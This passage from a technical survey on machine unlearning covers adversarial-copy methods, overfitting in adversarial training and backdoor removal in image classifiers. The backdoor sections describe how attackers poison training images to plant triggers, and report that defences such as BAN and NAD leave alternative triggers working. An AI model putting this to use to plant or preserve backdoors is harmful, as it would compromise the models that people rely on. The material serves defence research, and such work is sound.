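- a random point at the same distance from the original, with the adversarial label.

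They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on each set alone, with the forget set, and with all of the training data, and plotted its test accuracy. All four alternatives reduced accuracy significantly, especially without the retain set. With the real adversarial set, the model stayed fairly accurate even when it trained on nothing else, although every label in that set is wrong. The pattern was similar when the forget set was half of the training data.

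A small change to the image is not enough if its direction is random. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs, a random perturbation typically shifts the score by about a 55th (1/√3072) as much as a perturbation of the same length along the gradient. At the random points, the model therefore usually still predicts A, and the loss for label B is almost as high as on the original. In the two-class example, label B has a loss of 6.9 on the original and only 0.60 on the adversarial copy.

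These experiments support using the adversarial label to protect accuracy. They measure only test accuracy, not the remaining trace, so they do not show which set of examples best avoids memorisation. An alternative that lowers accuracy might still remove more of the trace, as the transferred copies did.

Boundary unlearning, a method from 2023, uses the first of these alternatives. As Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe it, the method alters an image with one FGSM step, then relabels the original with the class the model gives to the altered version. It then fine-tunes the model on the relabelled originals, without using the altered images.

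In tests with the retain set and a tenth of the data forgotten, boundary unlearning kept a test accuracy of 93.04%, but its forget-test AUC was 57.85% and its average gap was 3.48. With half the data forgotten, test accuracy fell to 50.16%, and the AUC was still 55.19%. In a second set of results for the same task, scored with an older membership attack, the model instead classified all of the forget set and 94.62% of the test set correctly after unlearning. It seems difficult to find settings that remove the trace of the forgotten data without ruining the model. These figures come from researchers proposing a competing method, although they searched the hyperparameter ranges that the original authors suggested.

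*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of damage, based on an analysis of gradient ascent and random labels. It finds that wrong labels on forget examples conflict with what a retrained model would predict nearby, and that the error spreads to retained and test examples the network represents similarly. Fine-tuning on the retain set reduces the damage but doesn't remove its cause. The paper suggests using soft labels (probabilities for all classes) from a small teacher model trained on nearby retained examples.

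The analysis does not cover adversarial copies, but the same conflict can arise in AMUN when a retrained model would label the copy A. This can happen even if training on B does little harm to test accuracy.

### Using adversarial examples in place of retained data

Adversarial examples can also be used to preserve what the model knows while another loss makes it forget. *Learning to Unlearn* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses them this way in instance-wise unlearning, where the operator has only the trained model and the individual images to forget. It uses gradient ascent to make the model misclassify those images, while also training the model on adversarial copies of them, labelled with the classes the attack targeted.

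For each copy, the method picks a random wrong class and runs PGD towards it. Earlier research had found that such perturbations contain features of the target class. A copy of a cat image aimed at "ship" may therefore contain some of the features the model has learned for ships, and training on it helps preserve the decision boundary around that class. The copies stand in for the missing retain set, so a model that memorised them would lose accuracy on the real retained images.

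The table shows test accuracy before and after the model forgets 16 or 256 images.

| Data | Copies per image | Images forgotten | Before | Gradient ascent alone | With copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 16 | 92.59% | 15.87% | 65.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 256 | 92.59% | 6.47% | 36.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 16 | 77.10% | 48.07% | 63.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 256 | 77.10% | 1.71% | 46.45% |
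| ImageNet-1K | 200 | 16 | 76.01% | 56.70% | 70.36% |
| ImageNet-1K | 200 | 256 | 76.01% | 0.46% | 38.25% |

The copies prevent much of the damage, but they are a poor replacement for real data. Even with them, forgetting just 16 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images lowers test accuracy by 27 points. The method also goes further than matching a retrained model, since training continues until the model misclassifies every image it is meant to forget. Cha and colleagues choose this aim, arguing that matching a retrained model can still leak information. But a model that misclassifies all of the forgotten images would make them easy to identify.

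Adding adversarial copies can lower test accuracy when the forgetting task is gentler. In another experiment, Cha and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model to correct its mistakes on unusual natural photographs. Adding the copies lowered test accuracy from 73.21% to 70.89% with 16 photographs, but raised it from 66.73% to 72.36% with 128.

In *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to models that recognise emotions in recorded speech. They make 20 targeted adversarial copies of each recording with 50 steps of PGD, starting from different random perturbations so that the copies vary. To make the model forget, they use gradient ascent or random wrong labels on the original recordings. They average accuracy over the seven emotions in an Italian speech collection, where guessing gives 14.3%.

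The original model had a test accuracy of 90.2%. After forgetting 30 recordings with random labels, its accuracy was 66.4% without the copies and 76.6% with them. For 100 recordings, the figures were 47.5% and 67.8%. The copies helped gradient ascent more at 30 recordings, raising accuracy from 22.8% to 75.7%. At 100 recordings, accuracy with the copies was only 36.0%, and the model still classified 30.2% of the forget set correctly, so it lost most of its accuracy without forgetting as much as intended.

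The unlearning target is again far from the result of retraining. A model trained without the 30 recordings classified 96.4% of them correctly, while the unlearning method stops only when accuracy on them falls below chance. The results therefore show that adversarial copies can preserve some general ability, but they do not show that the unlearned model resembles a retrained one.

Ren and colleagues also varied the limit on perturbation size from 0.1 to 1.0. Performance generally fell slightly as the limit rose, which they attribute to the copies becoming less like real recordings. However, they chose a limit of 0.7 for the version that uses only adversarial copies, so the smallest perturbations are not clearly the best.

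### Several copies per image

No experiment has tested whether making several copies per image would reduce memorisation in AMUN. The image and speech methods make 20 or 200 copies where AMUN makes one, but they use the copies to preserve accuracy, and their main experiments keep the number fixed for each dataset. After forgetting 256 images, the model kept a larger share of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, with 200 copies per image, than on CIFAR-10, with 20. But the network and the number of classes also differed, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the number of copies.

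A simple calculation, which is not from these papers, shows what a fair test would need to control. Let a be the log-odds of A on the original, and b the log-odds of B on each of n copies. Suppose that the model's steepness limits a + b to 7.1, as in the two-class example. Fine-tuning then minimises

log(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + n · log(1 + e⁻ᵇ), with a + b = 7.1.

With one copy, the model ends up 97% confident in A on the original. With 20 copies, that confidence falls to 88%, while its confidence in B on each copy rises to 99.4%. In this example, more copies therefore remove more of the trace, even though the model fits each copy better. But a single copy with 20 times the weight in the loss gives exactly the same result, so a test of whether variety helps would have to keep the total weight of the copies constant.

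Copies in different directions could still help in a real network. The network can memorise one copy by making its output change steeply in a single direction from the original, but memorising 20 can require steep changes in up to 20 directions, which may be harder to do without also changing its answer on the original. Copies that all lie in nearly the same direction would add little, so the random starts and varied target classes used for the speech recordings might matter more than the number of copies.

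## A fixed set or fresh examples

AMUN builds its adversarial set once, and the model then trains on the same altered copy of each forget image for ten epochs. Adversarial training usually generates new examples by attacking the current model before every update, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same example twice. Renewing AMUN's copies this way could make them harder to memorise, but would take far more computation.

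### How a stored copy goes stale

Ideally, PGD places each copy just past the point where the model's answer changes from A to B. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so moves that point. After some updates, the copy no longer marks where the model's errors begin.

The effect of training on a stored example depends on its label. In adversarial training, the label is correct, so the network learns to classify the example correctly. In unlearning, the label is the model's own wrong answer, so training makes the model more confident in that answer. In the earlier two-class example, the copy lies at a distance of 0.1 and the steepness limit is 71. The model's confidence in B on the copy rises from 55% to 97%, and the copy's push on the log-odds drops from 0.45 to 0.03. The model still misclassifies the copy, but the copy has almost no further effect on the weights.

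The boundary has moved closer to the original. If the log-odds change evenly between the two images, the boundary is now halfway between them, and a new search could find a copy just over 0.05 from the original. At that distance, the same steepness limit allows a margin of only 71 × 0.05 / 2 = 1.8, so training on the new copy instead of the old one would lower the model's confidence in A on the original from 97% to 86%. Replacing the copy a second time would halve the distance again and lower the confidence to 71%.

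Generating fresh copies therefore makes memorising harder in this example, because each new copy is closer to the original than the one the model has just fitted. But nothing in the procedure stops the model's confidence in A from falling too far. If a retrained model would be 95% confident in A, an unlearned model at 71% has forgotten too much. A real network could also fit the new copies anyway, by changing its output more sharply over short distances.

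### The cost of renewal

Wong and colleagues point out that an epoch of adversarial training with N steps of PGD takes about N times as many gradient computations as an ordinary epoch. Each step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the weight update then needs one more gradient.

As calculated earlier, a 50-step attack on 5,000 forget images takes 250,000 gradient computations per radius, compared with 9 million for retraining. The table shows how many are needed if the operator generates new adversarial copies during the ten epochs of fine-tuning.

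| How the operator makes the copies | Attack | Fine-tuning | Total | Share of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, with three radii | 0.75 million | 0.55 million | 1.30 million | 14% |
| Every epoch, with three radii | 7.50 million | 0.55 million | 8.05 million | 89% |
| Every epoch, with one radius after the first search | 3.00 million | 0.55 million | 3.55 million | 39% |
| Every epoch, with a single gradient step | 0.05 million | 0.55 million | 0.60 million | 7% |

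Repeating the full search every epoch uses nearly all the compute that unlearning saves over retraining. Starting each new search at the radius that worked last time would take less compute, provided that radius still works. Attacking the images batch by batch would make the copies fresher, and it takes no more compute than attacking them all at the start of the epoch because each image appears in only one batch per epoch.

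Renewing the examples with a one-step attack takes almost no extra computation, and it can work well in adversarial training. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in 12 minutes using FGSM from random starting points, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD with the same general speed-ups. Under a strong PGD attack, the FGSM-trained network classified 46.06% of test images correctly and the PGD-trained network 50.69%. For AMUN, however, the FGSM variant found more distant copies, which left more of the trace. One-step attacks can also fail completely, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

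### Five successive requests

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared fixed and fresh adversarial examples by having a ResNet-18 forget five sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one after another. In one version, they generated the adversarial examples for all five sets using the original model. In the other, called AMUN-A, they generated new ones using the updated model at each new request.

Both versions attack each image once, so they need about the same amount of computation. Making the copies in advance allows a faster response when a request arrives. But an operator doesn't know who will ask for deletion, so having copies ready for everyone would mean attacking all 50,000 training images, which takes 2.5 million gradient computations per radius.

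The researchers scored each step by taking the membership attack's AUC for distinguishing retained images from forgotten ones and subtracting its AUC for distinguishing forgotten images from unseen ones. A higher score means that the forgotten images look more like unseen data. A model retrained without a tenth of the data would score about 64 − 50 = 14 points.

AMUN-A had the best score at every step, with and without the retain set. The version with copies made in advance did slightly worse, but still better than the earlier unlearning methods. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the decision boundary after each request. They did not tune any method for this task and reused the settings they had found for forgetting 5,000 images at once.

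The small difference suggests that copies can remain effective after a few rounds of fine-tuning on other images. It is little evidence about memorisation, because both versions train on each copy for ten epochs without renewing it. The experiment is closer to the one with transferred copies, where copies from a separately trained model gave clearly worse results, so an earlier version of the same model is a much better source than a separate model.

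### Fresh examples that the network can predict

Fresh examples do not always prevent overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained against FGSM can suddenly lose all resistance to PGD, even though it gets new adversarial examples at every update. FGSM takes its direction from the gradient at the unaltered image, which depends on the network's weights. Training can therefore reshape the loss around the image until a single step in that direction no longer produces a damaging example.

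FGSM is exact when the loss is locally linear, meaning the gradient is the same everywhere within the radius. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measures this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random point within the radius. It is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated.

The paper tracked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. Until around epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the cheap attack was almost as damaging as the expensive one. Then three values changed within about an epoch:

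| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Anyone who monitors training only with FGSM would see a sudden improvement.

The collapse also occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, at a radius of 10/255, so it doesn't require a large network that can memorise individual images. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. When the researchers set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. They could not find any single filter responsible in deep networks.

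Unusually high accuracy under FGSM can also be a sign of label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct label because FGSM uses that label to calculate the gradient. In the three-pixel example, the attack changes every class A input by the signs (−, +, −) and every class B input by (+, −, +). A network that recognises these patterns can answer correctly without using the rest of the image. The usual symptom is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. The 86.7% in the table is suspicious because a similar collapsed network trained by Wong and colleagues classified 85.18% of clean images correctly.

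A similar fault could arise in unlearning if the model learned to associate a type of perturbation with the adversarial label. It would predict B whenever the pattern was present and keep its old confidence in A on the original image. Generating new copies with the same attack would not help, because they would contain the same pattern. This is a conjecture based on adversarial training, and the experiments on AMUN did not test it. The fault is less likely when the forget images have many different adversarial labels, since no single pattern would fit them all.

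### Random starts, added noise and gradient alignment

Random starts are the simplest remedy for catastrophic overfitting, but they work only with a suitable step size. At a radius of 8/255, Wong and colleagues got 44.01% accuracy under PGD with a step of 8/255 and 46.06% with a step of 10/255. With a step of 16/255, accuracy was zero again, despite the random starts.

This fits the explanation that random starts help by shortening the perturbation. For a radius ε, a step α of at most 2ε and an image with d inputs, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* derives the average squared length after clipping:

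E‖δ‖² = d · ( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 ).

At α = 1.25ε, the perturbation is typically 0.89 times as long as a plain FGSM perturbation. With ε = 8/255, this is about as long as a plain step of 7/255. At α = 2ε, the step size at which the network collapsed, the random start no longer shortens the perturbation, which is as long as in plain FGSM.

Two further experiments in the paper support this explanation. In the first, training with plain FGSM, with a step of 7/255 and no random start, gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% from random starts. Plain FGSM with the full step gave 36.35%. All three used early stopping. In the second, the researchers trained with ten-step PGD but set every pixel's change to exactly −ε or ε, so the network was never trained on anything in between. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD.

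These results weaken the argument that variety alone makes fresh examples useful. In these tests, their usefulness depended on whether the attack accurately found the current network's errors. But every example was new, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a small fixed set.

Random starts also have a limited range. They raised the largest workable radius on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, and accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. GradAlign, the paper's own remedy, goes further by penalising low gradient alignment directly. It adds a coefficient λ times the following term to the training loss:

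Ω = E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ],

where η is a random perturbation within the radius. The term uses only the direction of the gradients, so a network cannot reduce it just by making them smaller. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse even at a radius of 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. It took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because each update has to differentiate through a gradient. *SORA* (2026), a more recent paper on fast adversarial training, sets λ to 0.2 for every network and dataset when it uses GradAlign.

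In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first aligned the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then found they could drop the alignment term and keep only the noise. Their method resembles a random start, but it adds the noise to the image itself instead of the perturbation.

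The remedy that works can depend on the data. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at radii of 2/255 and 4/255, so GradAlign was unnecessary. At 6/255, FGSM with random starts collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet runs took too much compute to repeat with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance. None of these remedies addresses robust overfitting, which occurs even with fresh examples from strong attacks.

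For unlearning, gradient alignment might be more useful as a check. An operator could measure it around the forget images before and after fine-tuning. A sharp drop would suggest the model had fitted the copies by changing its output abruptly in a small region. The drop would not prove the trace remained, so the operator would still need a membership test.

### Unlearning a known trigger

Backdoor removal is the clearest example of training against a fixed perturbation. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, usually by adding a trigger pattern to some training images and giving them the same wrong label, the target class. The model works normally until the trigger appears. A defender who knows the trigger can add it to clean images and fine-tune the model on them with their correct labels. This may teach the model to ignore that pattern without removing its response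 to other patterns.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for other patterns that still work after such a repair. They used ResNet-18 and VGG-19, another image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. They planted four kinds of backdoor by altering 5% or 10% of the training images:

- BadNets puts a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner.
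- Blend mixes in a faint picture of Hello Kitty.
- WaNet warps the image slightly.
- Input-Aware uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image.

To find alternative triggers, the researchers first estimated a backdoor direction, the difference between the network's average internal features on clean images and on the same images with the trigger. Their feature-guided attack then ran up to 200 steps of PGD on each image to increase both the probability of the target class and how far the features moved along that direction.

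Fine-tuning on the known trigger for five epochs reduced its success rate to about chance, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The exception was Input-Aware, whose original trigger kept some effect. Alternative triggers found before the repair often still worked, and a new search on the repaired model again found strong ones.

The researchers also tested two published defences on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes the model while perturbing its internal activations, and NAD fine-tunes it to match a clean teacher network. The table shows how often each trigger produced the target class, where chance is 10%.

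| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences remove the response to the trigger but leave the backdoor in place. The results would support this if PGD and the feature-guided attack rarely succeeded at the same perturbation size on models that never had a backdoor. But the researchers did not run either attack on clean models. They tested those models only with the original triggers, which worked about as often as chance.

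This control matters because small perturbations also fool ordinary networks. Wong and colleagues' collapsed FGSM network had no backdoor, yet it misclassified every test image under PGD at 8/255. Forcing one particular class is harder than causing any error, so the rates are not directly comparable, but some of the success in the table is probably unrelated to the backdoor. The table's perturbation size is also unclear, because the paper gives 8/255 as its default but 32/255, an eighth of the brightness range, for its main results.

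An adversarial example that moves along the backdoor direction may still be an ordinary one. On a BadNets model, shifting the features of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%, so the direction may lead to the target class in general. An ordinary adversarial example aimed at that class would then tend to follow it as well. PGD without any feature guidance did about as well on some backdoored models, reaching 98.18% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

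The alternative triggers are also harder to use than a usual backdoor trigger. An attacker can add the same white square to any image, while the feature-guided attack requires access to the model and a separate search for each image. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a single alternative trigger that worked across many images would be stronger evidence.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned backdoored models on the alternative triggers with correct labels, but this barely worked. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, these triggers still succeeded 97.70% of the time for BadNets, 99.28% for WaNet and 95.73% for Blend. The rate was only 17.76% for Input-Aware, but unguided PGD of the same size had reached just 22.34% on that model before the repair. With a larger limit of 32/255, a new search succeeded 73.75% of the time even on the Input-Aware model. The researchers take this as a sign that the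 backdoor covers a broad region of the feature space. It could also mean that five epochs on stored adversarial examples do not make a network resistant to new ones.

The missing control does not affect the practical warning. A low success rate for the known trigger shows only that the model no longer responds to that trigger.

### Searching for a new trigger at every update

I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) does not need to know the trigger. It repeatedly searches for a pattern that fools the current model and updates the weights against it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, state the problem as

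min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are clean images with correct labels yᵢ, and C limits the size of the trigger. Adversarial training has the same structure but chooses a separate perturbation for each image. I-BAU uses one δ for all of them, because a backdoor trigger has to work on any image. The search looks for a δ that raises the loss on the correct labels, since the defender does not know the attacker's target class.

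Earlier defences reconstructed a trigger from the model and then trained the model to ignore it, as two separate steps. A natural improvement is to alternate between the steps, as adversarial training does. Zeng and colleagues tried this in 20 runs, using an existing algorithm to find shared perturbations. The trigger's success rate fell slowly and erratically, and varied a lot between runs.

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons. First, the existing algorithm finds a perturbation for each image and adds these perturbations together, so they can cancel out. Second, the usual justification for alternating is Danskin's theorem, which lets training treat the worst perturbation as fixed when computing the gradient for the weights, but only if the search has found the true maximum. In practice the search stops early. They also say the theorem requires a convex loss, but versions of it need only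 a smooth loss and a unique maximum over a closed, bounded set, so the inexact search is the stronger objection.

I-BAU corrects for the inexact search by accounting for how the trigger would change with the weights. If δ(θ) is the trigger that the search finds at weights θ, the full gradient is

dH/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ.

The first term is the ordinary gradient with the trigger held fixed. The second term adds the effect of the weights on the trigger. Computing dδ/dθ by retracing every step of the search would take a lot of memory, so I-BAU uses the implicit function theorem, which gives

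dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ.

This estimate of the full gradient is called the implicit hypergradient. The formula for dδ/dθ is exact only where ∂H/∂δ is zero, and there the second term is also zero. I-BAU therefore uses the formula as an approximation at points where the search has stopped early. It uses an iterative solver to avoid computing the full inverse.

A small example shows why this can help. Let θ and δ be single numbers and H = θδ − δ²/2. At θ = 1, the worst δ is 1, and the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ is 1. If the search stops at δ = 0.5, the ordinary gradient is only 0.5. The formula gives dδ/dθ = 1, and ∂H/∂δ is θ − δ = 0.5, so the second term adds the missing 0.5. The correction is exact here because H is quadratic, unlike a neural network's loss.

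Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a small VGG network with 5,000 clean images available for the repair. The table compares it with Neural Cleanse, an earlier defence that reconstructs triggers, then unlearns them. In the all-to-all attack, one trigger shifts each class to the next. All values are percentages on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | Trigger success before | After Neural Cleanse | After I-BAU | Clean accuracy before | After Neural Cleanse | After I-BAU |
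|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28 | 8.76 | 12.30 | 84.94 | 83.42 | 83.35 |
| Blend | 99.78 | 33.96 | 12.96 | 84.82 | 83.08 | 82.30 |
| Smooth (a faint low-detail pattern) | 99.24 | 46.88 | 18.30 | 85.34 | 83.72 | 83.46 |
| Trojan watermark | 99.96 | 6.02 | 3.42 | 84.92 | 81.76 | 83.58 |
| All-to-all | 85.02 | 82.88 | 10.46 | 86.38 | 85.38 | 80.34 |

Neural Cleanse does as well as I-BAU on BadNets, so a single reconstructed trigger can be enough. I-BAU does much better on Blend, Smooth and the all-to-all attack. Renewing the trigger may explain this, but Neural Cleanse also assumes that the attacker targets only a few classes, and the all-to-all attack targets all of them. Naive alternation keeps renewing the trigger too, so comparing it with I-BAU is more informative about the algorithm. Attack success rates fell faster and more smoothly with I-BAU, so how the update uses a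 fresh perturbation matters as well as its freshness.

The CIFAR-10 results may slightly overstate how well I-BAU works. The researchers reported its success rate at the point where its accuracy had dropped about as far as that of the best competing defence. A defender deciding when to stop would not have this reference point.

With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced the success rate of the Trojan watermark from 99.96% to 4.00%, although accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the success rate at 99.92%. I-BAU may work with so few images partly because it uses a single shared perturbation, which gives the model less to memorise than a separate one for each image. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues derive a bound on the error on unseen images with triggers. One term of this bound shrinks with the square root of the number of clean images. The corresponding term for separate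 perturbations is larger by a factor of √d (about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image), where d is the input dimension.

AMUN can't simply use a perturbation shared across images, because it has to lower the model's confidence on particular images without affecting others. I-BAU also differs in training on correct labels, so its success does not show that fresh adversarial examples with adversarial labels would remove evidence that an image was in the training data.

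Whether I-BAU removes alternative triggers is also unknown. Zeng and colleagues measured success with the triggers they had planted, and Abad and colleagues did not test I-BAU. A direct test would be to search for new triggers after applying I-BAU, both for individual images and shared across images, and to run the same searches on a model that never had a backdoor.

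## When to stop training

In adversarial training, the standard remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training before the error on attacked test images rises. Unlearning also needs a stopping point, but it is harder to find because the operator doesn't have the retrained model that unlearning aims to match.

### How robust overfitting develops

Rice and colleagues trained networks with PGD and measured their error on attacked test images throughout training. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. For ImageNet, they continued training models that other researchers had released. The table compares the lowest error at any point with the average error over the last five epochs, for attacks that limit the change to each pixel and attacks that limit the total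 Euclidean distance.

| Data | Per-pixel limit: lowest error | Per-pixel limit: final error | Euclidean limit: lowest error | Euclidean limit: final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The ImageNet increases are the largest but also the hardest to interpret. The final errors varied a lot between epochs, and under the per-pixel attack the error on clean images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so these models got worse in general. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack rose by 8.2 points while clean error fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone monitoring only clean test accuracy would have seen a small improvement.

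When overfitting starts depends on the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack dropped sharply just after the first cut in the learning rate, then began to rise. With smoother schedules, the error changed more gradually, but the networks still overfitted and their lowest error was higher. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, overfitting began before any cut. Rice and colleagues think this rate was already low enough for overfitting to start.

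With early stopping, ordinary PGD training matched newer algorithms. TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against resistance to attack, had a reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. With the same network and attack, PGD training reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). When TRADES ran to the end of training, its error rose to 50.6%, so its published result also depended on stopping early.

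Choosing a checkpoint by its test error uses information that should be kept for the final evaluation. Rice and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with 1,000 training images set aside for validation. The checkpoint chosen this way had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

Larger networks also overfitted, but they performed better. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered its best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so excess capacity alone does not explain the overfitting.

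### Alternatives to early stopping

Rice and colleagues also tested five other remedies on the ResNet-18, tuning the strength of each penalty and of cutout and mixup:

- L1 and L2 penalties add the absolute or squared sizes of the weights to the loss.
- Cutout blanks out a patch of each training image.
- Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.
- Semi-supervised training adds 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier has labelled.

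| Remedy | Lowest error under attack | Final error under attack | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| L1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| L2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Semi-supervised training | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

(The paper's appendix gives a final error of 51.4% for the L2 penalty, but also a rise of 8.8 points from the lowest error, which fits 55.2%.)

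Weak penalties did not prevent overfitting, and penalties strong enough to prevent it restricted the network so much that it did badly on both training and test images. Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping. Even with them, the operator had to choose a checkpoint, because the error under attack varied by almost ten points even after training converged.

Later work has partly overturned the conclusion about augmentation. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined methods such as mixup and cutout with a running average of the network's weights and got better results than early stopping. Without averaging, their results largely agreed with the earlier ones.

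### Why robust overfitting happens

One explanation for robust overfitting is that the network has too little data. Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a classifier to CIFAR-10, and robust overfitting disappeared. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) makes the related argument that adversarial training does not account for statistical error, the chance difference between a training sample and the distribution it comes from.

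Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the damage to hard training images. They ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, accuracy under attack began to rise on the 10,000 hardest images and to fall rapidly on the test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change.

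They then removed images from training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised test accuracy under attack from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. But removing the hard images lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%, so they were still useful for ordinary classification.

In another test, the network could reach 100% accuracy under attack on the 5,000 hardest images if it trained on them, but got about 0% if it did not. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the network can only memorise these images. Some of the contrast arises because they chose images that the network often got wrong. The removal experiment is stronger evidence because it measures the effect on separate test images.

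*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that lost their resistance to attack between the best and last checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, the network still classified the clean versions correctly, but smaller perturbations could change its answer. The paper concludes that the network keeps the useful features it has learned but also fits noise in the training images, which attacks can exploit. This would explain why clean error on CIFAR-10 did not rise.

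*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) looks for the cause of overfitting in the features that a network learns for each class. It reports that overfitting on CIFAR-10 is less pronounced at a radius of 2/255 than at larger radii. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern but attribute it to larger perturbations making hard images even harder. The effect of the radius therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right.

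*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a common framework for overfitting in ordinary training, robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists theoretical explanations based on what a network can represent, how stable training is and how learning unfolds. These explanations can overlap. For example, a network with too little data may memorise hard images by fitting their noise.

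### The missing target in unlearning

The test that left out 5,000 images is in effect a small retraining experiment. The network still had substantial accuracy under attack on easy images it had never seen, but almost none on hard ones. Although these networks were adversarially trained, the result suggests that the right amount of forgetting differs from image to image.

Ideally, gradient ascent would stop raising the loss on each forgotten example once it reached the loss a retrained model would have. But the operator doesn't know that value, and examples may reach their targets at different times. Stopping at any one moment would then forget some examples too little and others too much. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*.

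*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately simple model. Suppose each of N forgotten examples has one ideal stopping epoch, drawn independently and uniformly from T epochs. The probability that all N coincide is

T · (1/T)ᴺ = T¹⁻ᴺ.

If the ideal stopping epoch for each of three examples were equally likely to be any of ten epochs, independently of the others, the chance that all three would coincide is only 1%. In practice the ideal epochs are likely to be correlated, as the paper acknowledges, and an operator can accept stopping close to the ideal epoch for each example. The best stopping point is still a compromise between examples.

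Georgiev and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting the outputs of a retrained model, then fine-tuning the original model to match them. Because these target outputs are fixed, training can run until it converges. The predictions come from data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects the model's outputs. In its basic form, this requires training models on many random subsets of the data, so the approach makes most sense when the operator expects many deletion requests.

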